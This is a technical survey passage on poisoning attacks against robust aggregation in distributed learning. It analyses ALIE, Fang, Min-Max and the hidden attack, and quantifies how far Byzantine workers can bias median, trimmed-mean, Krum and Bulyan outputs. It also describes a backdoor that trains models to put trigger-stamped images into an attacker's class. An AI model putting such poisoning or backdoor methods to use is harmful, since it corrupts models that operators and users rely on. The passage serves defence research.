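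The objection is fair as far as the theorems go, since Yin and colleagues' bound already allows a bias of order εσ. The theorems don't establish whether the honest spread is small enough in practice for that bias to be harmless. The experiments tested this on two small networks, and for one of them the bias was clearly harmful. The reviewer who rewrote the formula thought these experiments too simple because they used small datasets and a single arrangement of workers. The same reviewer noted that Baruch and colleagues had overlooked DRACO, a defence in which several workers compute the same gradients so that the server can use the redundancy to recover the correct result. DRACO doesn't rely on false values being unusual, so staying within the honest spread gives the attackers no obvious advantage against it.

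In the conference version, Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) add a third dataset, CIFAR-100, and report that fewer than 25% of the workers can degrade accuracy by 50% on all three. For MNIST, this effect is much larger than in the preprint, where even shifting every worker by 1.5 standard deviations left accuracy at 77.8%. The numbers from the two versions therefore shouldn't be mixed.

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) independently tested ALIE against adversarial training, in which the workers train a model partly on images altered to fool it, and found milder effects on ordinary accuracy. They also had 51 workers, and used as many attackers as each rule is designed to withstand. Against the mean around the median, 24 workers sent values shifted by −1.5 standard deviations, close in size to the 1.45 that the formula gives when it counts only honest workers. Against Bulyan, 12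 workers used a shift of −1.

| Dataset and rule | Accuracy on ordinary images, % (no attack → attack) | Accuracy on altered images, % (no attack → attack) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, mean around the median | 99.0 → 94.0 | 92.8 → 46.2 |
| MNIST, Bulyan | 99.1 → 96.6 | 92.7 → 79.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mean around the median | 85.1 → 70.0 | 69.1 → 50.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, Bulyan | 88.9 → 78.1 | 70.0 → 60.1 |

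With almost half the workers attacking, the MNIST model still classified 94% of ordinary images correctly, but its resistance to altered images fell by half. Zizzo and colleagues took these figures from the round with the best accuracy on altered images. On MNIST with the mean around the median, that accuracy fell quickly afterwards. Bulyan did better than the mean around the median, the reverse of the original result, but it faced half as many attackers and a smaller shift. The workers also used a different optimiser, Adam, and sent changes to the model's weights instead of gradients, so it is hard to say why ordinary accuracy suffered less than in the original experiments.

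### The backdoor version

An attack that ruins a model's accuracy is easy to notice, and the server's operator can respond by blocking groups of workers to see what changes. Baruch and colleagues therefore consider a backdoor more useful to an attacker. A backdoored model works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, to which it assigns the attacker's label.

The attacker calculates μ_j, σ_j and z as before, but uses them as limits. Starting from the mean parameters, it trains a copy of the model on the backdoor examples with the loss

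$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\text{new}_j-\text{old}_j}{\max(z\sigma_j,\,10^{-5})}\right)^2$$

The first part rewards predicting the attacker's labels. The second penalises changes to the parameters relative to the permitted range zσ_j, and the small constant prevents division by almost zero. The weight α balances the two. After training, the attacker moves any parameter still outside μ_j ± zσ_j to the edge of that range, and all the Byzantine workers send the result. Unlike in the first version of the attack, each parameter can move in whichever direction and by whatever amount within that range suits the backdoor.

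Again 12 of the 51 workers were Byzantine, but z was only 0.2, and α was also 0.2. This z is well below the 0.60 given by the formula, and also below the 0.36 that results from counting only honest workers.

In one test, the backdoor was a single training image, which the model had to assign to the next class in order. It did so more than 95% of the time throughout training. In the other, the attacker took 1,000 random images each round, set a 5 × 5 pixel square in the upper left corner to full brightness, and labelled them all class 0. Baruch and colleagues then added the square to different images and counted how many the model put into class 0.

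| Rule | MNIST: accuracy, single image | MNIST: accuracy, square | MNIST: square obeyed | CIFAR-10: accuracy, single image | CIFAR-10: accuracy, square | CIFAR-10: square obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.4 | 96.0 | 36.9 | 58.4 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Mean around the median | 95.4 | 95.3 | 100 | 57.9 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
| Krum | 95.3 | 95.2 | 100 | 54.4 | 52.5 | 95.1 |
| Bulyan | 95.3 | 95.3 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 51.9 | 84.3 |

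All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for normal images. Without a backdoor, accuracy was 96.1% on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor lowered MNIST accuracy by less than one percentage point under every rule, so accuracy alone would hardly reveal it. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by up to almost eight points, but Baruch and colleagues argue that the operator of a new system probably wouldn't be suspicious, because they don't know what accuracy to expect.

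Plain averaging again did well, and on CIFAR-10 the square had no visible effect. But when the attackers raised z to 1 and α to 0.5 on MNIST, averaging produced a model that classified 95.6% of normal images correctly and put every image with the square into class 0.

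## How far can attackers move the aggregate in one round?

ALIE attackers keep their false values near the honest mean because they expect the server to discard anything further out. They don't need this caution against the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, which select values by their sorted order rather than their distance from the others. False values therefore do the most harm when they lie beyond every honest value, though even then the harm is limited. If 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine and the honest values follow a normal distribution, attackers can move the median by about 0.39 standard deviations per parameter in one round, and the trimmed mean by about 0.51.

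### The ceiling for one parameter

If one worker raises the value it sends for some parameter, every position in the sorted list holds the same value as before or a larger one, so neither the median nor the trimmed mean can fall. An attacker who wants a high output can therefore keep raising its values without lowering the output until they are all above the largest honest one, after which raising them further has no effect.

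Jia, Fang and Gong (2023), in *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning*, work out what the two rules then return. They study workers that exchange vectors directly, without a server, but the sums are the same. Let h_(1) ≤ … ≤ h_(n−f) be the sorted honest values. With an odd number of workers, the largest possible outputs are

$$\mathrm{Med}_{\max} = h_{((n+1)/2)}, \qquad \mathrm{TM}_{\max} = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{k=f+1}^{n-f} h_{(k)}$$

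The smallest possible outputs mirror these. In the earlier table of seven workers, the honest values for parameter 1 were 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.6. Two attackers could therefore put the median anywhere from 0.8 to 1.1, and the trimmed mean anywhere from about 0.77 to 1.2. Jia and colleagues show that attackers can hit any target inside the range exactly. For the median, they can all send the target. For the trimmed mean, some send values past the honest extremes, which the rule discards, and the others send values that make the average of what remains equal the target.

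Suppose there are 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, and the 39 honest values are spread as a normal distribution predicts. When all the false values are at the top, the median is the 26th smallest honest value. About 65% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the median is about 0.39σ_j above the honest mean.

The trimmed mean drops the 12 false values from the top and the 12 lowest honest values from the bottom. This leaves the upper 27 honest values, with nothing removed from their own upper tail. The share dropped is p = 12/39, or 0.308, and the cut falls at q = −0.50 standard deviations. The average of what remains is

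$$\frac{\varphi(q)}{1-p} = \frac{0.352}{0.692} \approx 0.51$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The 26th honest value is also the middle one of these 27, so the two ceilings are the median and the mean of the same set. The mean is larger because the set has a long tail above and a sharp cut below.

For other shares of attackers in a large group, the same calculation gives these ceilings:

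| Share of Byzantine workers | Median, in units of σ_j | Trimmed mean, in units of σ_j |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.09 |

When the attackers' share ε is small, they can move the median by at most about 1.25ε standard deviations, in line with the order εσ in the theorem of Yin and colleagues. Trimming more than f values from each end brings the trimmed mean closer to the median. With 12 attackers among 51, dropping 18 values from each end lowers the maximum shift from 0.51 to about 0.42 standard deviations, although the formal guarantee becomes looser. More trimming also raises the error when nobody attacks.

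There is a limit to how far attackers can move the trimmed mean even when the honest values aren't normally distributed. For a given honest spread, the average of the upper n−2f honest values is furthest from the honest mean when those values all equal one number and the lowest f all equal another. The distance is then √(f/(n−2f)) standard deviations of the honest values in that round, or 0.67 with 12 attackers among 51. These attackers can't move the trimmed mean further than that. The same calculation gives a limit of 1.34 for the median, but a lopsided distribution can put the median 0.97 standard deviations from the mean even without attackers.

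A standard definition of robustness now bounds the error in this way. An aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n−f of the vectors, the squared distance between its output and their average is at most κ times their variance. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) gives a κ of order f/(n−2f) for the trimmed mean after a preliminary step that mixes neighbouring vectors. The 0.67 above is the square root of this κ, up to a constant factor.

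### When hiding helps

The picture changes for the mean around the median, which averages the values closest to the median and so does respond to distance. If the 12 attackers all send the same value, the aggregate moves by about these amounts, in units of σ_j:

| False values, in σ_j above the mean | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean around the median, n−2f values | Mean around the median, n−f values |
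|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 3.0 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Very far | no limit | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0 |

The version that keeps 27 values (n−2f) shifts most when the false values are about one standard deviation out, because most of them then enter the average. When they are further out, the rule discards them, and the only remaining error comes from the displaced median, which centres the window of honest values in the wrong place. The version that keeps 39 values (n−f) recovers the honest mean when the false values are far off, as in the example of seven workers. It shifts most when they are about 1.5 standard deviations out, because almost all of them still enter the average.

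In a group of only 39, chance variation changes these figures. The trimmed mean changes only slightly, with its ceiling averaging about 0.50 instead of 0.51 and its shift at 1.5 about 0.45 instead of 0.47. For the mean around the median that keeps 27 values, the shift at 1.0 averages roughly 0.5. At 1.5 the false values lie at the edge of the window, so the rule keeps several of them in some rounds and none in others, and the average shift rises to roughly 0.35. Plain averaging shifts by about the same amount, yet it did better when Baruch and colleagues tested the same numbers on handwritten digits. Their gradients may have been too far from a normal distribution for this arithmetic to settle such a close comparison.

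Attackers therefore need to stay within the honest spread against the mean around the median, but not against the median or the trimmed mean. Any false value comfortably above 0.39 has the full effect on the median, whether it is 0.6 or a million. Staying within the spread weakens an attack on the trimmed mean, and at 0.6, roughly the shift that ALIE's formula gives for 12 attackers among 51, the attackers move it only half as far as they could. The only reason to stay within the spread against these two rules is that something else may catch extreme values, such as a distance-based rule or an operator who looks for outliers.

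Plain averaging is even more sensitive to large values than the median and trimmed mean, but less sensitive to small ones. At 1.5 standard deviations, it moves by only 0.35, less than either of them. If the server's operator knew that attackers would never go beyond 1.5 standard deviations, plain averaging would be the better choice.

### From one parameter to the whole vector

A shift of 0.51σ_j in one parameter sounds harmless, and for one parameter it is. But the attackers can shift every parameter at once. If each is off by bσ_j, the length of the whole error vector e is

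$$\|e\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} b^2\sigma_j^2} = b\,\sigma$$

Whether this stops training depends on how it compares with the true gradient g. The server steps against g + e, and for a small step size γ the loss changes by approximately

$$-\gamma\, g\cdot(g+e) = -\gamma\left(\|g\|^2 + g\cdot e\right)$$

The loss rises if g·e is below −‖g‖². This is impossible unless the error is longer than the gradient, so bσ > ‖g‖ is a necessary condition for reversing descent. It is sufficient only if the attackers can point the error straight against the gradient. Under a coordinate-wise rule they can choose the sign of each shift, but its size can't exceed bσ_j. Their best choice is to push each parameter's value against the sign of g_j, which reverses descent if

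$$b\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sigma_j|g_j| > \|g\|^2$$

Suppose that a model has 10,000 parameters, each with an honest standard deviation of 1. The honest spread σ is then 100, and 12 attackers among 51 can give the trimmed mean an error of length 51. If every entry of the true gradient has size 0.5, the gradient's length is 50, and the attackers can shift each entry by 0.51, which is barely enough to turn the step uphill. If the gradient has the same length but only one nonzero entry, they can reduce the aggregate along the gradient by only 0.51, because their shifts to the other 9,999 entries are at right angles to it.

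Early in training, the gradient is usually large and the attackers can only slow the descent. As the model improves, the gradient shrinks towards zero but the noise from random batches remains, so the attackers can eventually reverse the descent. The basic version of ALIE ignores the gradient's sign, so some of its shifts oppose the descent and others speed it up.

### Why random noise does little

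One of the simplest tests of a robust rule is the Gaussian attack, in which each Byzantine worker sends an arbitrary random vector. Very large noise destroys plain averaging, but the attack is one of the weakest against the median and the trimmed mean.

Each false value is equally likely to be far above the honest ones or far below them, so with 12 attackers, about six land on each side. If the split is even, the trimmed mean removes all 12 false values along with the six largest and six smallest honest values, which causes no bias. An uneven split does cause a bias. The number of false values on the upper side typically differs from six by 1.7, and each extra one moves the trimmed mean by about 0.075σ_j, so the typical error is 0.13σ_j. For the median it is about 0.11σ_j. Both errors are smaller than the sampling error of a plain average of the 39 honest workers, which is 0.16σ_j.

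The signs also vary randomly across parameters and rounds. In a model with 80,000 parameters, all 12 false values would fall on the same side for only about 39 parameters in a given round, and for a different 39 or so in the next. The error is nearly at right angles to the gradient and largely cancels over time.

Small random values do no better. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) included a Gaussian attack that draws its values from the estimated distribution of the honest ones. On most of the paper's tasks, the attack changed the error rate of the median and the trimmed mean by three percentage points or less. Passing either test shows only that a rule can cope with false values on both sides of the honest mean.

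Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, suspect that the median held up in Yin and colleagues' experiment with mislabelled digits for the same reason. Wrong labels probably produce gradients that lie above the honest ones for some parameters and below them for others, with no pattern that would help an attacker, whereas an effective attack puts all the false values for a given parameter on one side.

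### Values just beyond the honest extremes

The main attack of Fang and colleagues follows directly from the limit on how far attackers can move the aggregate. In each round, the attackers work out whether a parameter would rise or fall without them. If it would fall, they send values above the largest honest one, and if it would rise, they send values below the smallest. Fang and colleagues prove that no other choice moves the trimmed mean further in the wrong direction, and they use the same values against the median. Any values past the honest extreme work equally well in theory, but the attackers draw theirs at random between the extreme and twice its value, or half its value when going past the extreme means moving toward zero, so that they don't stand out to an operator.

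This version requires the attackers to know every honest vector. In the weaker version, they know only what their own workers would honestly have sent, and they use that to estimate the direction, mean and standard deviation. They then send values three to four standard deviations from the mean. With 80 honest workers and normally distributed values, such a value lies beyond all the honest ones with a probability between 0.898 and 0.998.

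The experiments had 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, so attackers could move the median by at most 0.32σ_j and the trimmed mean by at most 0.42σ_j. The table lists test error rates, in percent, with no attack, with the weaker attack and with the full-knowledge attack. CH-MNIST consists of tissue images from cancer patients.

| Task | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 12 → 23 → 52 | 13 → 19 → 29 |
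| MNIST, neural network | 6 → 14 → 23 | 6 → 28 → 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 10 → 26 → 28 | 9 → 21 → 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 17 → 69 → 69 | 17 → 57 → 63 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis, neural network | 2 → 14 → 15 | 3 → 17 → 18 |

Knowing the honest vectors helped attackers surprisingly little in most of the neural-network tests. The limit on how far attackers can move the aggregate is lower for the median than for the trimmed mean. This difference showed clearly in the logistic regression, where the median's error reached 29%, compared with 52% for the trimmed mean. But in the neural networks the two rules did about equally badly, and on MNIST the median did worse.

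In these experiments, Fang and colleagues sorted the workers into groups and gave each group a disproportionate number of examples with one label, so the data was not identically distributed across workers. These differences add to the noise from random batches and widen the honest spread, which raises the ceiling on how far attackers can move the aggregate. The damage is therefore probably greater than it would be if the same workers held evenly mixed data.

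The same team used a different attack against Krum, which would reject a vector beyond the honest extremes in every parameter. The attackers start from the current model and move every parameter in the wrong direction by the same amount λ. They begin with a large λ and halve it until Krum selects the false vector. Honest vectors do not dilute the vector Krum selects. For the MNIST neural network, the attack raised the error from 11% to 77%, a far larger increase than under either coordinate-wise rule.

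### Inner product manipulation

Existing guarantees bound the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient, but a step within that bound can still go in the wrong direction. Xie and colleagues therefore propose a test of robustness based on the condition for descent, in which the expected aggregate must have a non-negative inner product with the true gradient. They argue that the older theorems, even if true, are not enough to protect training.

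Their theorem about the median covers the worst case, where honest workers have a majority of one. If all the false values lie below the honest ones, the median is then the smallest honest value. They prove that attackers can make the inner product negative whenever

$$\max_j |g_j| < \frac{\sigma_{\min}}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}$$

where σ_min is a lower bound on the standard deviation of every parameter. With 25 workers and 12 attackers, the right-hand side is 0.29σ_min. The condition is cautious because it has to hold for any distribution. If the values are normal, the smallest of 13 lies on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the attackers can reverse the sign of any entry smaller than that.

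If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2, the median of all five values is −0.1. The honest mean is 0.1, so the median has the wrong sign, yet no plausibility check would reject it because it is one of the honest values.

Xie and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers and batches of 50. After training had made some progress, they replaced 12 of the workers with attackers who all sent −c times the mean of the honest gradients. The median failed with c = 10 and c = 0.1. Training stalled with c = 0 and succeeded only with c = −10, when the false vectors pointed in the right direction.

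The failure at c = 0 surprised them, and they suggest that it comes from added variance, but there is a simpler explanation. When attackers send 12 identical values out of 25, the median equals their value whenever at least one honest value lies on each side of it. Once the gradient is small, most parameters have both positive and negative honest values, so if the attackers send zero, the median is zero and the model stops moving. At c = 0.1, the server takes a small step backwards for nearly every parameter for the same reason.

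At c = 10, the false values are mostly outside the honest range, and the median shifts as far as the attackers can move it. The attack therefore works on the median whether the false values are inside or outside the honest range. Krum, with 11 attackers among 25, failed at small positive c but withstood the attack when c was large enough. Xie and colleagues point out that Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum against the negative of the true gradient scaled to a large length, which Krum can withstand.

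These results come from attackers who make up 48% of the workers. At that share the ceiling is 1.67σ_j, more than four times the 0.39σ_j for 12 attackers among 51, so the experiments don't show that a small minority could stop training in this way. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark survey of poisoning attacks and defences, repeats the underlying criticism that most robust rules bound the distance from the honest mean but neglect the direction.

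### Min-Max and Min-Sum

The attacks so far either exploit a known rule or use a fixed recipe. In *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), Shejwalkar and Houmansadr instead use optimisation to find an attack. All the Byzantine workers send the honest mean plus γp, where p is a fixed direction and γ is as large as some constraint allows.

If they know the rule, they choose γ to move its output as far as possible from the honest mean. If they don't, they use one of two constraints designed to get past any rule:

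- **Min-Max:** the false vector's distance from every honest vector must not exceed the largest distance between two honest vectors.
- **Min-Sum:** the sum of the false vector's squared distances from the honest vectors must not exceed the largest such sum for an honest vector.

Min-Max usually allows a larger γ, because one unusually distant pair of honest vectors is enough to loosen it.

When honest vectors consist of the same mean plus independent noise, any two of them are about √2·σ apart. A false vector shifted by a length s from the mean is about √(σ² + s²) from each honest one. These distances are equal when s ≈ σ, so both constraints let the attackers shift the whole vector by about σ, the honest spread. If they divide this shift among the parameters in proportion to σ_j, each parameter moves by about one standard deviation. Min-Max and Min-Sum then amount to ALIE with z close to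 1.

That is more than ALIE's formula gives in these experiments. For 10 attackers among 50 workers, the original formula gives z ≈ 0.47. The version that counts only honest workers, which *SoK* presents as the definition of ALIE, gives 0.25.

The attack's effect depends a great deal on the direction p. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions: the negative of the honest mean, the negative of its sign in every parameter, and the negative of the vector of standard deviations. The standard-deviation direction did the most damage on CIFAR-10 for every rule they compared except Krum, while the sign direction did the most on MNIST. Attackers can choose a direction in advance by simulating training among their own workers, with a few of them acting as attackers, and seeing which direction does the most harm. These small simulations ranked the directions in the same order as the full runs.

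Attackers made up 20% of the workers in these tests. The figures below are percentage points of accuracy lost when the attackers know the honest gradients. "Tailored" means they also know the aggregation rule. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records, and FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer. AlexNet and VGG11 are image-recognition networks.

| Task and rule | Accuracy without attack, % | Fang | Tailored | ALIE | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
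|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet), trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet), median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG11), trimmed mean | 75.5 | 25.2 | 37.2 | 28.4 | 34.5 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (VGG11), median | 73.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 | 28.9 | 34.4 | 30.3 |
| Purchase, trimmed mean | 92.0 | 1.8 | 23.4 | 2.3 | 16.9 | 5.4 |
| Purchase, median | 87.4 | 0.2 | 11.0 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
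| MNIST, trimmed mean | 96.2 | 1.8 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 11.6 | 9.3 |
| MNIST, median | 93.2 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| FEMNIST, trimmed mean | 86.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 19.1 | 29.7 | 26.8 |
| FEMNIST, median | 77.1 | 2.7 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 26.7 | 17.1 |

Several of these results fit the one-parameter calculation. The median, which has a lower ceiling, lost less accuracy than the trimmed mean under the worst attack on every task except FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, Min-Max did nearly as much damage as the tailored attack, although it isn't designed for a specific aggregation rule. In the calculation, a shift of one standard deviation with 20% attackers moves the trimmed mean by about 0.31σ_j out of a possible 0.42σ_j, and the median is already at its ceiling. Even when attackers had to estimate the honest gradients from their own data, the tailored attack on the same network lowered the trimmed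 mean's accuracy by 45.0 points and Min-Max lowered it by 38.7.

The results for the attack of Fang and colleagues are much harder to reconcile with the ceiling. That attack moves the trimmed mean as far as possible for every parameter, so no tailored attack can produce a larger shift in a single round. Searching for the best γ also gains the tailored attack little, since any very large γ works equally well against the median and the trimmed mean. Yet the tailored attack did nearly three times as much damage as Fang's on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet.

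Direction is probably part of the explanation. Fang's attack opposes the current gradient, whose entries change sign during training, especially when they are small. The vector of negative standard deviations pushes every parameter's value in the same direction in every round, and so does ALIE, with the opposite sign. A small push in a constant direction seems to do more harm than a larger one whose direction changes. With z at 0.47 or less, ALIE moves the trimmed mean by at most about 0.16σ_j in this setting, well under half the ceiling, but it still reduced accuracy more than Fang's attack did for all ten combinations in the table.

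But direction can't explain the gap on MNIST, where the tailored attack worked best with the opposite of the gradient's signs, the same direction that Fang and colleagues use. Once the false values are past the honest extremes, both attacks should produce the same trimmed mean, and so about the same loss of accuracy. The reported losses are 11.0 points for the tailored attack and 1.8 for Fang and colleagues' attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute their advantage to better tailoring and a better direction, but neither applies here, so the gap may come from how they implemented one of the two attacks. Their figures are averages of three runs, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

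The comparison is therefore good evidence that Min-Max and Min-Sum are strong attacks, but weaker evidence that values beyond the honest extremes are a poor choice. Later work has nevertheless used a steady direction. *XFED* (2026) describes an attack called PoisonedFL that deliberately keeps its false updates consistent from round to round.

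## Does the hidden attack defeat coordinate-wise rules?

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the hidden attack against distance-based rules such as Krum, a year before ALIE. One form of the attack makes a very large change to a single parameter, and the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean stop it almost completely. The other form makes a small change to every parameter. It biases both rules, but by no more than the upper bounds that hold for any attack on them.

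In both forms, all the Byzantine workers send the same vector,

$$b = \bar{v} + \gamma E$$

where v̄ is the mean of the honest vectors, E is a fixed direction, and γ is the largest number for which the rule still accepts b. An omniscient attacker can find γ by running the rule on its own copy of the messages before sending anything. Min-Max and Min-Sum later reused this template with other directions and other limits on γ.

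### A spike in one coordinate

In the first form, E is 1 for one parameter and 0 for all the others. Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the honest values for each have a standard deviation of 1, so that σ is 100. Two honest vectors differ slightly in every coordinate, and these differences add up to a squared distance of about 20,000. The false vector equals the honest mean in 9,999 coordinates, which contribute only about 10,000 to its squared distance from an honest vector. The attacker can add another 10,000 in the remaining coordinate by setting γ = 100. The false vector is then no further from the honest vectors than they are from each other, but one of its entries is wrong by 100 standard deviations.

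The permitted spike grows with √d, so a model with a million parameters would allow a spike of 1,000 standard deviations. *Cronus* (2019), which proposes another defence, generalises this to p-norms, under which small disagreements in every coordinate add up to a distance of order d^(1/p).

Several attackers can use a larger spike than one attacker can, because their identical vectors are at distance zero from each other. The table shows roughly how large the spike can be, in standard deviations, before Krum or the medoid rule selects an honest vector instead, with 51 workers and the same 10,000 parameters. The medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to all the others.

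| Rule | 1 attacker | 12 attackers | 24 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 100 | 136 | 490 |
| Medoid | 100 | 172 | 1,220 |

Both rules return one of the received vectors unchanged, so the whole spike enters the model. If one standard deviation is 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.1, a spike of 136 standard deviations moves the parameter by 0.136 in one round. After 100 rounds in the same direction, the parameter has moved by almost 14, which is very large for a weight in a small network. The other parameters receive exactly the honest mean and adapt to a network with one weight that is far too large. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that training can still converge, but to a useless model, because the loss of a neural network isn't convex and training can settle at many poor solutions.

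None of this contradicts Krum's theorem. As Xie and colleagues restate it, the theorem applies only if the true gradient is longer than ησ, where η depends on n and f. For 12 attackers among 51 workers, η is about 23.5, so the gradient in the example would have to be longer than 2,350, far more than the spike of 136. Their condition for the coordinate-wise median is weaker, with η = √(n−f), or about 6.2, but it still allows a large error. Both conditions concern the length of the error, which is the same whether the error is spread over 10,000 coordinates or concentrated in one.

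### Why the median and trimmed mean stop the spike

A coordinate-wise rule compares the spike only with the honest values for the same parameter. The median stays within the range of those values, and the trimmed mean discards all 12 copies of the spike. The remaining error is about half a standard deviation or less, instead of 136.

The attack makes the median more accurate in the other 9,999 coordinates. There the attackers send 12 copies of the honest mean, which land in the middle of the sorted list. If the honest values are normally distributed, the median equals the honest mean in more than 99% of those coordinates, and the whole error vector is only about half a standard deviation long. Without the attackers, the median of the 39 honest workers would typically miss their mean by 0.12 standard deviations in each coordinate. The error vector would then be about 12 standard deviations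 long, so by this measure the attack reduces the server's error.

Xie and colleagues found the same difference between the two kinds of rule using cruder errors. They trained a digit-recognition network with 20 workers and, for each of the first 1,000 parameters, corrupted one of the 20 values by flipping four of its bits. The network trained well with the median and the mean around the median. With Krum and Multi-Krum, it got stuck at bad solutions whatever number of attackers the rules were configured for. In another test, they divided the parameters among 20 servers, and on one server each incoming value had a 0.05% chance of being multiplied by −10²⁰. Again, only the two coordinate-wise rules worked. These errors may have left Krum no clean vector to choose, whereas the hidden attack leaves the honest vectors intact.

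This is why Bulyan has a coordinate-wise second stage. If a vector with a spike gets through the first stage, the spike lies far from the median for its parameter and doesn't enter the average. (The hidden attack is nevertheless said to defeat trimmed means on networks without a server, a result of Guo and colleagues that Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, cite.)

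### A small shift in every coordinate

The spike depends on Euclidean distance adding up many small differences. A server could avoid this by using the maximum norm, which measures the distance between two vectors as their largest difference in any one coordinate. The second form of the attack handles that case by setting E to 1 for every parameter, so every value moves by the same amount γ.

For the same 10,000 parameters, this is how far a single attacker can shift each value it changes while staying about as close to an honest vector as another honest vector would be:

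| Shift, in standard deviations | Euclidean distance | Maximum norm |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate changed | 100 | 5.7 |
| All coordinates changed equally | 1 | 1.8 |

The maximum norm is much stricter about the spike. But it's more lenient about the even shift, because it doesn't depend on how many coordinates are off. A shift of 1.8 in every coordinate has a Euclidean length of 180, which is more than the Euclidean test allows.

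This second form is close to ALIE, which sends μ_j + zσ_j instead of μ_j + γ. If every parameter has the same standard deviation σ, the two attacks are identical when γ = zσ. Otherwise, γ is large relative to the honest spread for parameters on which the honest workers nearly agree, and small for noisy ones. The next table shows how far each attack moves the median when 12 of 51 workers are Byzantine, with γ = 1 and z = 1.

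| Honest standard deviation σ_j | Shift from the hidden attack | Shift from ALIE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 3.9 |

In the hidden attack, the false value for the first parameter is ten standard deviations from the honest mean. The median limits its effect, so the attacker gains nothing from the excess distance. The false value for the third parameter is a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean, so the attacker shifts the median much less than it could have. Scaling by σ_j therefore makes the attack more effective against coordinate-wise rules, and makes the false values harder to notice where the honest workers agree closely.

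Both attacks exploit the fact that a vector can be small in every coordinate and still large in norm, a weakness that *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes. According to the same paper, the problem is worse when workers hold different kinds of data, because honest values then vary so much that a filter can reject little.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's experiments give some evidence on whether the scaling matters, but they don't isolate its effect. Two of the directions they compared are the sign direction, which shifts all parameters equally, and the standard-deviation direction, which scales each shift by σ_j. Against Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the equal shift reduced accuracy by 16.3 points and the scaled shift by 36.8, but on MNIST the equal shift usually did more harm. The scaling may not explain the whole gap, because only the scaled shift keeps the same signs throughout training.

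### The 2018 experiments

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the two network designs that Baruch and colleagues later copied for ALIE. The targets were Krum and two other rules:

- **GeoMed** is the paper's name for the medoid. The name is misleading, because the geometric median proper is the point with the smallest total distance to the received vectors, and it need not be one of them.
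- **Brute** examines every possible group of n−f vectors, picks the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages it. This is far too slow for large groups of workers.

The attack badly damaged training under all three rules. Brute's averaging dilutes the spike, but not enough. In the example with 10,000 parameters, a spike of 100 standard deviations from 12 attackers would still be about 31 standard deviations after averaging over 39 vectors. By contrast, training with Bulyan went about as well as training with a plain average of honest gradients.

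The comparison slightly favors Bulyan because it is designed for a smaller share of attackers than Krum and Brute. The table of permitted spikes shows how much difference that can make. The medoid was also a weak baseline. In the tests of Xie and colleagues, it failed when six attackers among 20 workers simply sent huge multiples of the negative gradient.

A more important gap is that El Mhamdi and colleagues didn't test the coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean on their own. Their results are strong evidence against relying on distance alone. Bulyan stopped the spike using selection followed by coordinate-wise trimming, but the results don't show whether the selection was necessary. Judging by the arithmetic above, the median alone would also have stopped the spike, with less computation and while tolerating up to twice the share of attackers.

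### What Bulyan's bound leaves open

El Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that, in each coordinate, Bulyan's output differs from the honest vectors by at most order σ/√d. A distance-based rule, by contrast, can let through an error of order σ in one coordinate.

The first stage selects n−2f vectors, at most f of which are false, so most are honest. In the second stage, the median of the selected values in each coordinate lies between two honest values, and enough honest values are nearby to keep the final average close to them. The error is therefore limited by how far apart the honest values are. Two honest vectors are a distance of order σ apart, so they typically differ by order σ/√d in one coordinate.

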